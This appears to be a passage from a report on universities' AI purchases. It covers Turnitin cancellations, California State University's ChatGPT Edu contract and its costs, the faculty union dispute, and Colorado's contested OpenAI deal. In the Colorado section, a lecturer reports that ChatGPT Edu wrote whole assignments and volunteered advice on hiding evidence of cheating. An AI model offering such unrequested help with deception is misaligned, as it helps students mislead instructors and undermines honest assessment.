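- Southampton objected to the use of students' work to train AI. Turnitin told Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* that it "may use anonymised student submissions" to improve its tools.
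- Newcastle and Westminster have also decided not to renew. At Newcastle the education committee made the decision, according to Luckhurst (2026), in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts*, and several other British universities were considering whether to keep paying.

Washington State University kept Turnitin's plagiarism checker but cancelled its AI detector in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), the vice provost's memo to instructors, estimated that with a 1% error rate, the detector would have falsely flagged about 1,485 pieces of work in autumn 2024. That estimate is somewhat too high because it assumes that students wrote all 148,547 pieces themselves, although other studies have found error rates above 1%. The figures from misconduct hearings are more persuasive. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases ended in a finding of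 "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted only a detector's result as evidence.

In the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), a faculty member replied that the university already prohibited instructors from relying on the detector alone. Some instructors used its results only as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier work. That use is reasonable, but the hearing figures suggest that others ignored the prohibition. The faculty member also complained that the university was buying more AI products while giving faculty less help identifying misuse.

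Faculty learned in the middle of the semester that the university was cancelling its AI detector subscription. The university acted then because the subscription was up for renewal. The Senate accepted this explanation but said faculty should have had more warning, and asked how they could have a say in university-wide software subscriptions.

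## California State University's contract with OpenAI

In January 2025, California State University (CSU), the largest public four-year university system in the United States, agreed to pay OpenAI about $16.9 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu for roughly 470,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff. The deal is probably the best-documented AI purchase by any university, because reporters and critics have obtained the contract and some of the planning documents, partly through open-records requests.

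### From a recommendation to a contract

CSU set up an advisory committee on generative AI in 2023, and the committee published its recommendations in the summer of 2024. One was that all students, faculty and staff should have access to generative AI. Another was that campuses should work together on pilot projects, according to The Orion, the student newspaper at CSU's Chico campus.

Over two budget years, CSU had put less than $200,000 toward training faculty and testing and licensing AI tools. In its budget request for 2025–26, it asked for $7 million, warning that students would otherwise fall behind in AI literacy.

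In an internal planning document from December 2024, university leaders who were considering OpenAI described a partnership with the company as "a huge branding opp", according to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI*. Publicity was therefore one of the attractions, but the phrase doesn't show how much it mattered compared with price or data protection. Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, told NPR that the document showed how thoughtfully the system had approached choosing a vendor.

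CSU's chief procurement officer, David Beaver, signed the contract on 17 January 2025, according to DeHoyos's opinion piece in The Orion, *A dirty secret in disguise*. The OpenAI executive's signature on the contract (OpenAI, 2025) has the same date.

Officials presented CSU's AI strategy to a joint committee of the trustees the same month. Steve Relyea, the chief financial officer, talked about equal access to AI tools and a new board of industry partners. One trustee, Lillian Kimbell, brought up union opposition to AI and hoped CSU would work with faculty and employees "as we go forward". The Orion's account of the meeting does not mention the OpenAI contract, so the trustees may not have known that CSU was about to buy, or had just bought, a particular product.

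CSU announced the purchase on 4 February. *ChatGPT's biggest deployment yet* (Fore and Suarez, 2025) described it as the largest use of ChatGPT so far. The chancellor, Mildred García, told faculty and staff by email that CSU would become the country's first and largest "AI-powered" public university system. The plan also included Adobe, Google, Microsoft and several other companies, but EdSource, a California education news site, reported that the OpenAI contract was the largest agreement in the plan.

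### Why there were no competing bids

CSU did not invite offers from other companies, and its officials expected questions about this. According to prepared answers from 2025 obtained by NPR, officials were to say that the deal was "essential for the success of the CSU's AI strategy", and that after extensive research CSU had found OpenAI "uniquely positioned to meet our needs".

CSU's argument that the deal was essential to its strategy explains why it wanted a chatbot for everyone, but not why it chose OpenAI over Google or Microsoft. Its claim of extensive research is more relevant, but the public has to take that comparison on trust. A formal competition would have put the comparison on record, along with other companies' prices.

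Clark told NPR that OpenAI's offer was the most cost-effective one that could reach more than half a million people. Public records give this some support. LAist, a Los Angeles news organisation, used them to compare what several public universities had paid for ChatGPT, and CSU's price per user was the lowest it had found at the time. But the comparison covered only OpenAI's prices, so it doesn't show what other companies would have charged CSU, which chose not to invite bids.

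### Officials' reasons and critics' objections

In LAist's *Why did the CSU spend millions on ChatGPT amid a budget crisis?*, Clark and Leslie Kennedy, who oversees academic technology, gave equal access as the first reason for the purchase. Some students and staff were paying $20 a month for individual subscriptions, which others couldn't afford. Some campuses had also started to negotiate their own deals, so a student's access would have depended on which campus they attended.

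Many people at San Diego State had signed up for ChatGPT with their university email addresses, so the campus could see who was paying. James Frazee, its chief information officer, described a "dramatic difference" between the haves and have-nots, according to The Orion.

Martha Lincoln and Martha Kenney, two professors at San Francisco State who have campaigned against the contract, replied that ChatGPT Edu is not an educational technology and so does not need to be equally distributed. This argument would convince only someone who already agrees that the product has little educational value. Zach Justus, who directs faculty development at Chico State, thought some students would use the premium version anyway, and that without a system-wide licence they would be the students with more money.

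Jobs were another reason. Clark said that employers already expected graduates to have AI skills, and that AI tools would become as fundamental as the internet. California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* cites more than 100,000 AI job postings in California in 2024, though many of those jobs presumably require much more than experience with a chatbot. Brad Erickson, president of the union chapter at San Francisco State, argued that a broad education outlasts specific technical skills, which go out of date quickly.

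CSU's argument about data protection is more concrete. The contract prohibits OpenAI from training AI models on what people type into ChatGPT Edu or what it produces for them. Clark added that no third party could access the data. However, Monique Sendze, Chico State's chief information officer, told The Orion that the university could look at detailed usage data in some circumstances, such as when investigating a breach of its policies, though nobody would actively monitor conversations. A student worried about a misconduct charge might therefore feel safer with a personal account.

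The most common objection was the cost. In September 2024 CSU faced a $397 million cut in state funding. The state later reduced this to $144 million and then deferred it, but CSU still estimated a budget gap of $2.3 billion. Sonoma State announced layoffs and closed programmes in January 2025, the same month CSU signed the contract.

The contract was about 0.13% of CSU's annual budget of $8.5 billion, so cancelling it would not have closed the budget gap. But the $13 million a year that CSU later agreed to pay would pay the salaries of about 160 full-time faculty at $79,500 each, the minimum the faculty union was asking for, before benefits. San Francisco State alone was proposing to lay off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track faculty, according to Lincoln and Kenney's AAUP article, *Cal State's War on Working-Class Education*.

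Lincoln and Kenney also cited a National Education Policy Center report that found no evidence beyond "commercial marketing claims" that such chatbots help people learn. They went too far in writing that ChatGPT Edu differed from the free version only in not using conversations for training. It also has features the free version lacks, as a graduate student who relied on them told NPR.

Their point about evidence is harder to answer. CSU's trustees asked how the university would know whether the investment had worked, and Clark told LAist that a firm was developing measures of learning outcomes, efficiency and environmental impact. In its FAQ after the renewal, CSU listed the numbers of people with access, training and funded projects, and promised that it "will measure" the effect on learning. CSU seems to have renewed the contract without any published evidence that ChatGPT Edu had improved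 learning. Students had been using it for less than a year, which left little time to collect such evidence, but that is also a reason to be cautious about defending the purchase on educational grounds.

### What CSU paid per person

The contract started small. Faculty and staff got accounts first, and students got them in July 2025. LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* gives the number of licences and the price for each period, so readers can calculate the cost per licence.

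| Period | Licensed users | Price | Price per licence per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 40,000 | about $1.9 million | about $8.00 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 500,000 | $15 million | $2.50 |
| Each year from July 2026 | 675,000 | $13 million | $1.60 |

A CSU spokesperson said that the renewal cost less per subscriber than the first contract, and these figures show that this is true. (The university's FAQ gives the new price as "$1.60 per user" without a period. It must be per month.)

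But most of these licences may have gone unused. By September 2025, just over 140,000 of the 533,000 eligible people, or about 26%, had activated their accounts. The first contract cost about $1.76 a month per eligible person, or about $6.70 a month per activated account. The cost per regular user was probably higher still, because some people will have activated an account and hardly used it. However, students had only had access for about two months by then, and the number of accounts has presumably grown since.

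The same issue affects CSU's comparison with other companies. At the time of the renewal, the closest rival offered a price of $8.00 per user per month, which is five times OpenAI's. For 675,000 users, that would come to nearly $65 million a year. But if CSU had bought licences only for people who used them, the rival would have cost less than OpenAI for anything up to about 135,000 users, slightly fewer than the number of accounts in September 2025. OpenAI's offer was therefore clearly the better deal for a university that wanted to cover everyone, and not so clearly better for one that was willing to cover only those who asked. (The rival might also have charged more per person for a smaller order.)

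Buying licences only on request would have left out students who didn't know about them or felt unsure about asking. A policy of equal access should help these students most.

The renewal also covers 142,000 people beyond CSU's current students and employees, because graduates can now keep their accounts for up to a year. This helps graduates who are looking for work, but adding them lowers the price per licence without lowering the cost per current student or employee. That cost fell from about $2.35 a month in the last year of the first contract to about $2.03.

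CSU's average monthly spending rose from about $940,000 under the first contract to almost $1.1 million under the renewal. The first average was lower because that contract covered so few people in its first six months.

### The survey of 94,000 people

In autumn 2025 CSU invited students, faculty and staff on all its campuses to answer a survey about AI. More than 94,000 responded, a little under 18% of those eligible. CSU published the results in April 2026 as *Ahead of the Curve*. The California Legislature's *SB 928* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and CSU faculty, calls the survey the largest of its kind in higher education.

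| Finding | Students | Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI regularly for coursework or work | more than half | about 60% |
| AI has had a positive effect on their learning or work | 64% | 56% |
| AI has had a negative effect on their learning or work | 35% | 52% |
| Sceptical that AI benefits education overall | 65% | 59% |
| Worried about its effect on creativity | 83% | 82% |
| Worried about its effect on job security | 82% | 78% |
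| Worried about its effect on the environment | 80% | 84% |

CSU asked faculty about positive and negative effects in separate questions. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so some faculty reported both. David Goldberg, an associate professor at San Diego State who co-wrote the survey, said that a student could use AI a lot, see real advantages and still see its disadvantages.

Clark told NPR that the survey showed strong support for AI, since majorities of students and faculty reported a positive effect. Critics could point out that majorities also doubted AI was good for education. Both readings are accurate, but neither is much evidence of what people thought of the contract, because CSU did not ask whether they agreed with its decision to spend millions of dollars on ChatGPT.

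The survey's other questions can't tell us whether respondents thought CSU should pay for ChatGPT. Someone who uses the free version every day could think CSU was wasting its money, and someone who worries about AI and jobs could want the university to pay for it because of that worry. One more question would have settled this, and the answer would have been useful because CSU ran the survey several months before it had to decide about renewal.

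People with strong feelings about AI may also have been more likely to respond. Goldberg acknowledged that CSU didn't know what the other 82% thought, but considered the responses fairly representative of different fields of study and demographic groups.

The most useful result for judging the contract is that about one student in five used the version of ChatGPT that CSU provided. Some 84% of students used ChatGPT, and about a quarter of them used CSU's version. Most used the free version, though CSU's better version also cost them nothing.

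This was probably partly because students had only had access for a few months. The Cal State Student Association, which represents students across the system, suggested other reasons in a February 2026 white paper. Many students did not know about ChatGPT Edu or were unsure how to use it, and some distrusted how the system might handle their data. CSU's main arguments for the contract apply only to people who use the licensed version. A student who stays on the free version gets neither the premium features nor the contract's data protection.

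### The renewal

CSU announced on 19 May 2026 that it was renewing the contract for three years at $13 million a year. It can cancel each year with notice. Faculty had delivered a petition in January asking CSU not to renew.

The university's FAQ gives data privacy as the most important reason for staying with OpenAI, followed by consistency. People were already using ChatGPT Edu in their courses and work, and a new product would have meant starting again. In 2025 Clark had explained the short first contract by saying that the technology was changing quickly and something better might come along. By 2026 familiarity with the product had become a reason not to switch. The University of South Carolina used much the same argument for its own renewal, and the argument will probably be even stronger in 2029.

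CSU can cancel the contract each year, which gives it some protection. The University of California announced its much cheaper contract six months after CSU's renewal, which gives CSU a good reason to ask OpenAI for a lower price.

CSU still had no system-wide policy on using ChatGPT Edu in teaching, learning or research, as Lincoln and Kenney pointed out in *Paying the Costs of AI Centrism*. Like most of the universities described earlier, CSU left this to individual instructors, and its FAQ states that faculty retain full authority over their classrooms.

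That choice is defensible, but it fits poorly with an argument for equal access, because every student had the same account while the rules on using it changed from one course to the next. The student association complained that some professors encouraged students to learn about AI while others penalised any suspected use, and only a third of students in the survey said their professors taught them to use AI effectively. When CSU announced the renewal, Patrick Lenz, by then the chief financial officer, promised faculty "clear, consistent and student-centered guidance", but a spokesperson had no further details the next day.

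Some students continued to object to the contract. On 20 October 2026, a group at San Diego State protested and called on CSU to cancel it (Hyson 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). San Diego State had been one of the first CSU campuses to introduce its own AI tools.

### Two accounts of consultation

CSU and its critics disagree about whether the university consulted people, but they are often talking about different decisions.

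| | Before the first contract | Before the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| CSU | It consulted faculty members, though not their union, and its advisory committee had recommended access for all | The advisory committee and its three subcommittees unanimously recommended renewal |
| Critics | Only two professors and one student, all on the committee, knew about the initiative | CSU went ahead despite a petition and an unresolved labour case |

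Lincoln and Kenney wrote that, apart from two professors and one student, nobody among CSU's 27,000 faculty and 460,000 students had heard anything about the initiative before the chancellor's email. That claim is too sweeping to verify, and officials had presented parts of the strategy to the trustees a few weeks earlier. Still, other people describe the same surprise. The union learned of the initiative from a press release. According to Times of San Diego's *Cal State struck a surprise deal with OpenAI* (2026), Katie Karroum, the student association's vice president for systemwide affairs, was shocked by the announcement and would have expected the chancellor's office to meet with the association first.

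CSU's account is compatible with this. Its spokesperson, Amy Bentley-Smith, told The Orion that CSU had consulted "faculty members, rather than the union", but did not say how many. If she meant the professors on the advisory committee, the two sides agree on the facts and disagree only about whether talking to two professors counts as consulting the faculty.

The committee's published recommendation is better evidence for CSU. Anyone who read it in the summer of 2024 could have known that universal access was under discussion, but not that CSU would choose OpenAI or what it would pay.

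CSU consulted more widely before the renewal. The advisory committee includes students, faculty and staff, and the unanimous recommendation from it and three subcommittees is a serious argument for renewing. The argument would be stronger if the FAQ explained who had appointed the members and whether they had considered ending the service without replacing it. People who would rather not introduce AI may be unlikely to join a committee that advises on introducing it.

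The FAQ also credits "nearly 100,000 community members" with helping to shape CSU's approach. Most of them seem to be survey respondents. If so, the figure includes tens of thousands of people whom CSU never asked about the contract. In its white paper, published three months before the renewal, the student association said that students felt excluded from decisions about AI.

### The union's complaint to the labour board

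The California Faculty Association represents about 29,000 CSU professors, lecturers, librarians, counsellors and coaches. In October 2024, before the union knew of the OpenAI contract, its delegates voted to seek terms in their own labor contract that would stop AI from replacing members' work and stop the administration from forcing members to use it.

The day after CSU announced the initiative, the union demanded that CSU halt the plans until the two sides had negotiated. California law requires CSU to "meet and confer" with the union about changes to working conditions, which essentially means bargaining in good faith. A week later CSU replied that it was unclear what change the union had in mind. On 13 March 2025 the union filed a charge with the Public Employment Relations Board, the state agency that hears such disputes, according to the California Faculty Association's *Unfair Practice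 Charge on A.I. Initiative Filed Against CSU Admin*.

CSU and the union disagree about whether providing a chatbot changes anyone's working conditions. CSU says it doesn't, because faculty are free not to use the chatbot. The union argues that the initiative could affect faculty's workload and assignments and lead to job losses.

The union's point about workload is reasonable, since an instructor who never opens ChatGPT may still have to redesign essays and exams because students use it. But most students were already using ChatGPT, mostly a version that CSU had not paid for, so it may be hard to show how much of the extra work came from the contract. The argument about jobs depends more on what CSU might do later, since CSU officials have said they have no plans to replace faculty with AI.

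In January 2026 the labour board issued a complaint against CSU, an early step that sends a case towards a hearing. The board had not yet decided who was right, although Lincoln and Kenney described the complaint as upholding the union's charge. The two sides failed to settle on 11 March. A hearing before an administrative law judge began in June and was due to continue on 23 July, according to the California Faculty Association's *CFA’s PERB Hearing on Management’s AI Initiative Now Underway*. The judge will then propose a decision, which either side can appeal. There was no sign of a decision by early December 2026. CSU had renewed the contract in May for three more years, before the board could decide whether CSU should have negotiated over the first 18 months.

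In a separate complaint, which ended sooner, the union alleged that Sacramento State's chief AI officer, Alexander Sidorkin, had created a mental health chatbot for students and a tool that interpreted the union's contract, and had asked professors for course materials to build tutoring bots. Sidorkin denied creating the mental health chatbot and told CalMatters (*Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*, 2026) that he had only recommended ChatGPT to students who couldn't find a counsellor. He also said that 18 professors had sent materials on the first day, so at least some faculty wanted the tutoring bots.

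The union withdrew that complaint in March 2026 after Sacramento State agreed to negotiate before introducing bots intended mainly to do faculty members' work or to evaluate them. The promise is narrower than the one the union wants from the whole system, and it probably wouldn't cover ChatGPT Edu, which people use for many purposes.

### From the bargaining table to a strike vote

The union has also pursued its demands on AI through legislation and a new employment contract. It co-sponsored SB 928, which requires every CSU faculty member, and the official instructor of every course, to be a person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, and it became law on 27 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 928* (2026). No senator voted against it, and CSU took no position.

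The law prevents CSU from offering a course with no human instructor, but it expressly lets employees use AI to help with their work. A campus could therefore still encourage professors to leave more grading to AI and then give them larger classes, a possibility that Patrick Oberle, a geography professor at Sacramento State, described to CalMatters. Oberle said that this had not happened in any formal way.

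The California Faculty Association's proposed contract article on AI would protect both faculty who use AI and those who refuse to, strengthen faculty rights over course materials, and keep AI out of decisions on hiring, evaluation and tenure. The union says in *Strike Authorization Vote* that management has rejected its demands on AI.

Negotiations broke down on 10 July 2026. In mediation in September, the two sides agreed on a few matters, such as sick leave and holidays, but not on AI, pay or workload, according to the California Faculty Association's *Bargaining FAQs*. The dispute then went to fact-finding, in which a three-person panel hears both sides and recommends a settlement that neither has to accept.

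On 3 December the union announced that its members would strike from 1 February 2027 if they had no new contract by then. About 97% of those voting had authorised a strike. It would continue indefinitely, unlike the union's one-day strike in 2024. Farzan (2026) reported in *Cal State faculty say strike begins February 1* that the fact-finding hearing was due on 10 December and that the union could not legally strike until the process was complete.

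The strike vote is about pay, workload and academic freedom as well as ChatGPT. James Martel, who sits on the executive board of the union's San Francisco State chapter, said that AI had ended up lower on the list than it should have because members had so much else to worry about. The AI article would give instructors a contractual right to refuse to use ChatGPT Edu, but it would not cancel the OpenAI contract, so CSU would keep paying for their accounts.

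## What faculty said about consultation, and what faculty bodies could change

Faculty without a union like California State's have to rely mainly on their senate or assembly. Surveys give a rough idea of how often faculty felt left out of AI decisions. Minutes from the University of Colorado show in more detail what a faculty assembly could still change after the administration had signed a contract.

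### Who leads AI decisions, according to surveys

In December 2024, the AAUP emailed 5,000 randomly selected active members three times about a survey on AI and other educational technology. About 500 members from nearly 200 campuses replied within two weeks, and 71% of them said that administrators overwhelmingly led AI decisions and initiatives.

The AAUP invited 5,000 randomly chosen members, but the 500 who replied were self-selected. If the 500 had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points. The 71% represents about 355 people, or 7% of those invited. The figure for all 5,000 could in principle be anything from 7%, if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, to 97%, if they all agreed. Both extremes are very unlikely, but members with a grievance had more reason to reply. People who join the AAUP also probably care more about shared governance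 than most academics do. The AAUP acknowledges that the results don't necessarily represent its members or academic workers in general.

Some other figures in the AAUP's report are hard to interpret. It gives the share of respondents who thought AI had made people less enthusiastic about their jobs as 76% in one place and 38% in another. The higher figure may include milder answers.

The survey does show that faculty had this complaint on more than a few campuses. Some respondents described universities subscribing to AI tools for students, such as the writing assistant Grammarly, without involving faculty or students. The AAUP's *New Report Calls for Faculty Control in AI Decisions* quotes one respondent who blamed administrators for making "what they thought was only a tech decision". This plausibly explains how faculty get left out even when nobody intends it, since a university that treats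 a chatbot as software will send the purchase to the people who review software.

An administration can lead a decision and still consult faculty, so the 71% does not measure how many universities failed to consult. The survey also took place at a fairly early stage, about two months before California State announced its contract.

The American Association of Colleges and Universities, with Elon University, ran a larger survey that covered what institutions had done about AI but not who had decided it. Watson and Rainie's *The AI Challenge* (January 2026) reports answers from 1,057 American faculty members, collected in October and November 2025. The association surveyed faculty it already knew of, so this sample was not random either.

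| What faculty reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They had written AI rules for their own students | 87% |
| Their institution had a task force or similar group to oversee AI | 55% |
| Their institution had written guidelines on AI in teaching and learning | 48% |
| Their institution had AI partnerships with companies or other outside organisations | 43% |
| Their department had written guidelines | 35% |

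The 55% with a task force and the AAUP's 71% are compatible, since a provost can appoint a task force and still lead the decision. Another 20% did not know whether their institution had such a group. Some of the AAUP's respondents may likewise have thought that administrators were acting alone because they had not heard of a committee with faculty on it. (If so, the committee had not done much to consult them.)

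Surveys of administrators tend to count policies. The AAUP cites a 2024 Inside Higher Ed survey of provosts in which 20% of institutions had published an AI policy, but that figure does not show who wrote the policies. The closest thing to a check on the AAUP's result is the EDUCAUSE surveys described earlier, in which leadership and technology staff were more prominent than AI committees or teaching staff. The respondents to those surveys had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little say faculty had. Administrators therefore probably did lead in most cases, although 71% is not a reliable estimate of how often.

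### Colorado signs with OpenAI

The University of Colorado announced in February 2026 that it would provide ChatGPT Edu to students, staff and faculty on all four campuses. Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026) reported a price of $2 million a year for up to 100,000 users. That is about $20 per person, close to what California State pays. A university spokesperson said the main reason was equity. The agreement was for three years and renewable annually, according to CPR News' *CU faculty, staff and students push back against university-controlled AI rollout* (2026).

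Jed Brown, a computer scientist who co-chairs the AAUP chapter at Boulder, said that the chair of the Boulder Faculty Assembly had learned of the partnership only the night before. Brown said this at a special meeting on 16 April, according to the *BFA Special Assembly Meeting Minutes* (2026). The chair, Alastair Norcross, was presiding, and the minutes record no correction from him. Faculty at Boulder and Denver also told CPR News that the university had not consulted its own experts in AI, ethics or education. Hundreds of faculty, staff and students signed a letter of dissent.

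The university held that the contract did not affect teaching. Its announcement in CU Connections (2026) promised that faculty would "retain control over whether and how AI tools are used in their classrooms". If so, faculty already had the authority that mattered to them, and the administration could buy the software like any other. But many faculty thought that giving every student an account would affect their courses whatever their syllabuses said.

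Their objections had some effect over the following months:

| What faculty asked for | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A later launch | The university moved student access from 31 March to at least 14 August, but gave faculty and staff access on time |
| Better protection for student data | The university and OpenAI amended one section of the contract on 19 March |
| Changes to other clauses, such as the one on legal liability | None by the special meeting in April |
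| A say in the system's AI policy | The IT office revised the draft after faculty comments |
| Cancellation or non-renewal | The contract was still running, with no public sign of a renewal decision |

Norcross credited faculty with the delay. The University of Colorado Faculty Council's *Faculty Council Minutes* (2026) describe the delay as a way to avoid disruption and give faculty time to prepare and write policies. Both accounts can be true. Faculty had good reason to want the time, because under the original plan students would have received ChatGPT Edu mid-semester, after training that Norcross said took him about five minutes.

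The delay was longer than the one the Boulder Faculty Assembly had been considering. In March, assembly member Deb Palmer submitted the *Resolution to Postpone Deployment of ChatGPT Edu* (2026), which asked the chancellor to delay deployment until after a short term in May. The assembly voted on 2 April to set the resolution aside. By then faculty and staff had had access for two days, and students would not get it before August, so there was little left to postpone. But the August date did not address the resolution's other request, that the campus restrict faculty from sharing student work with ChatGPT Edu until faculty had adopted an ethics policy and approved the training.

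### The amended clause and the other objections

Faith Boninger, who studies schools' contracts with technology companies, explained the amendment at the special meeting. The original contract had let OpenAI use students' data for commercial purposes, including data that could still identify them after the company removed their names. Boninger thought the new wording referred to privacy laws but allowed much the same use.

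Her argument is based on the federal law on student records, which lets a university treat a technology company as a "school official" under certain conditions. The company can then see student records without each student's consent. One condition is that the university controls the service. Boninger said that Colorado could not control OpenAI because the university had no access to the company's internal policies and proprietary information. She also objected that the contract set no clear limit on how long OpenAI could keep student data, and that it let the company share the data with a changing list of subcontractors.

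This was one specialist's reading, and the minutes record no reply from the university's lawyers. But it is much more specific than a general complaint about privacy, and the university would have found it more useful before signing.

Other speakers raised objections that amending the data section could not resolve. Brown objected that the university had agreed to indemnify OpenAI, meaning it would cover certain legal costs for the company. Lori Emerson, who teaches media studies, pointed out that some students would still pay $200 a month for a better version, which weakened the equity argument. Jeremy Koch, a mechanical engineer, calculated that $2 million could buy a thousand laptops for low-income students or pay about 20 people to support first-generation students. Emily Yeh, a geographer, wanted the university to cancel the contract, or at least not renew it, because of the emissions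 from data centres.

Jonathan Lack, who teaches cinema studies, had tested ChatGPT Edu. It wrote whole assignments on request and in one case gave unrequested advice on hiding the evidence. Lack found no more protection against cheating than in the free version. The university could easily have run a test like this before buying.

### The speakers who defended AI

Joshua Nunziato, who teaches sustainability in the business school, told the special meeting that AI could transform teaching and that faculty should embrace it. He encouraged students to use AI under detailed guidelines and thought their work had improved. AI also helped him give students better and faster feedback, though he did not let it grade for him. He challenged an earlier speaker's mention of thousands of studies of bias in language models, saying he had found only two credible ones showing that AI made racial or gender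 bias worse than it already was among people.

Jeremiah Contreras, also from the business school, shared some of the concerns about OpenAI but thought it riskier for faculty not to engage with AI. Students were already using AI products that didn't protect their data. In March 2024, the business school had set up committees and written syllabus statements, including wording for instructors who wanted to ban AI. Contreras argued that instructors should consider AI in every course but need not use it in every one.

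David Paradis, the assembly's chair-elect, read out a third defence of teaching with AI on behalf of a faculty member who he said feared social and professional consequences. This surprised Yeh. Norcross replied that people might feel intimidated even when others were willing to listen, and that opposition to the contract seemed stronger than support, "or more audible".

Three of the 18 contributions at the assembly meeting mainly defended AI in teaching, but that doesn't mean a sixth of Boulder's faculty held this view. As with the AAUP survey, people who were angry about the contract had more reason to take part.

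The meeting is better evidence that people could oppose the contract without opposing AI. None of the three defenders argued that OpenAI was the right choice, and Nunziato noted that ChatGPT Edu was not one of the most advanced models. Sheiva Rezvani, who directs undergraduate programmes at an institute that teaches courses on AI, did not want the university to contract with OpenAI. Loren Hough, a physicist whose lab often uses AI, said that ChatGPT had given the worst answer when students put the same question to several models. A student, Nate Wasylik, thought that heavy users of AI and people who hated it could agree to oppose the contract, since the heavy users didn't want the university to spend money on an inferior model.

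### An AI policy that began in the IT office

While faculty argued about the contract, the University of Colorado was also writing its first system-wide AI policy, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The system's IT office proposed the policy and submitted the *APS Justification* (2025) on 12 November 2025. Ravinder Singh, who chaired the faculty committee responsible for educational policy, told the special meeting that his committee had not initially known about the draft, even though AI had come up two years earlier in its work on another policy. The drafters met the committee in December and sent the text to faculty, who returned many comments.

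The University of Colorado's first draft committed it to "leveraging AI innovations". A later draft changed this to "supporting the responsible exploration" of AI technologies. The new phrase at least leaves room to explore a technology and decide not to use it, but neither phrase obliges anyone to do anything. In April, Singh still thought the draft was incomplete and too focused on compliance. The university posted a revised version on 13 April and took comments for 11 days, according to Montez (2026), in *OPE Policy Alert*.

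The final policy took effect on 24 August. It recognises that faculty have primary responsibility for the curriculum, including decisions about using AI tools in it. The president and the chancellors make the final decisions about AI, except in the academic matters that the regents' rules assign to faculty.

This helped faculty by putting their authority over AI in teaching into a binding text, but it doesn't clearly settle the argument about the contract. Brown had told the assembly that the OpenAI purchase broke the regents' rule on faculty control of teaching. The policy's wording makes it easier for an administrator to reply that the rule covers the use of AI in a course, while a licence for 100,000 people is a decision for the president.

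The Boulder assembly also wrote its own guidance. Before the launch, Norcross had asked the assembly's technology committee for four pages on ethical AI use, and the committee produced six, plus about 20 pages of answers to common questions. On 23 and 24 April the assembly voted 46 to 1, with two abstentions, to recommend that the provost maintain guidelines of this kind. According to the Boulder Faculty Assembly's *BFA General Assembly Meeting Minutes* (2026), the motion also opposed using AI to replace employees or to decide on hiring and tenure. An amendment asking for formal faculty representation on any AI advisory or oversight group passed 44 to 0.

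These votes were nearly unanimous but advisory. Faculty had the most influence over decisions the university had not yet finalized, such as the policy and the student launch, and much less over the terms it had already signed.

### The committee that the AAUP proposed

The AAUP's answer to this problem is a committee that can act before a contract exists. Faculty, staff and students would each elect members, and the committee would oversee all educational technology, including AI. Its proposed powers cover the whole life of a product:

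- **Before a purchase**, it would have access to every part of the procurement process and press for an assessment of the tool's likely effects.
- **While the university used the product**, it would examine what happened to people's data, with university money to pay for the work.
- **If it objected**, it could challenge the purchase. The university might agree in advance to cancel any contract that the committee found "harmful or unhelpful".

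The AAUP also wants faculty to see contracts, prices and the alternatives the university considered. It recommends clauses that make vendors liable for harm their products cause, which is roughly the opposite of the indemnity Brown described at Colorado. It advises unionized members to write its recommendations into their union contracts, and other members to work through senates.

Early access is the most valuable of these powers and the easiest to defend. At Colorado, it would have let Boninger raise her concerns while the university could still negotiate or back out. The power to cancel is harder to justify. Almost any product is unhelpful to somebody, so an elected committee could call a service unhelpful and cancel it even if thousands of people relied on it. A university could reasonably require the committee to show serious harm, or give it a formal vote only when a contract came up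 for renewal.

### Speed, confidentiality and security

The main reasons for leaving AI contracts to administrators are the need to move quickly, keep vendors' terms confidential and judge technical risks. All three have some force, but they don't justify leaving faculty out until the night before an announcement.

University of Colorado president Todd Saliman told the Boulder assembly that the university chose OpenAI because so many people already had ChatGPT accounts under their university email addresses, which raised concerns about security, privacy and equity. On this view, longer consultation means people keep putting university data into personal accounts for longer. Singh called the appeal to high usage a bandwagon fallacy. He was right that popularity doesn't make ChatGPT a good product for teaching, but it is a fair reason to protect existing users.

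It is harder to believe that there was no time to consult anyone. Officials met Singh's committee about the AI policy in December 2025, and Norcross said the contract's first year began in January. The university then made students wait four and a half months longer than planned. Even a few weeks of consultation in the autumn might have avoided some of that delay.

Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle, but a university can discuss what it needs from a chatbot before it talks to any vendor. It can discuss how long a company may keep student data, for example, without revealing anyone's prices. A few elected faculty members could also read a draft contract in confidence, although they couldn't then tell their colleagues much about it.

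Security staff know things that most professors don't, but Colorado's critics included a computer scientist and a specialist in education technology contracts, both already employed by the university. An elected committee might not have included either of them, so it would need to be able to consult such people.

### Consultation before a decision

The clearest example of faculty involvement before a purchase is still the University of Michigan's 2023 committee. But the provost and the CIO convened it, so it was not the elected body the AAUP has in mind.

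Other universities asked people to comment on a draft. In December 2025 the provost's AI advisory group at Buffalo State, a public university in New York, surveyed faculty and staff about a draft AI statement. Just under 100 people gave usable answers, which ranged from "It looks perfect" to the view that no use of AI was ethical. One person objected to the promise that instructors could set their own rules, because students needed consistency. Several asked which AI tools the university had approved, since the draft banned unapproved tools for university business but did not list the approved ones. So the survey found at least one gap that the university could easily fix. Some people asked why the university was promoting AI at all, but their comments had no obvious place in a consultation on rules for using it.

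The University of California and its Academic Senate also disagree about consultation on the university's new contract with OpenAI. The Senate complained that there was too little, and the university replied that it had consulted, according to Song (2026), writing for a Korean news site. The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that faculty also warned the deal could look like an "endorsement" of AI in all courses. Judging the university's reply would require knowing whom it consulted, how early, and whether those people could have recommended against buying anything.

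### Colorado's renewal decision

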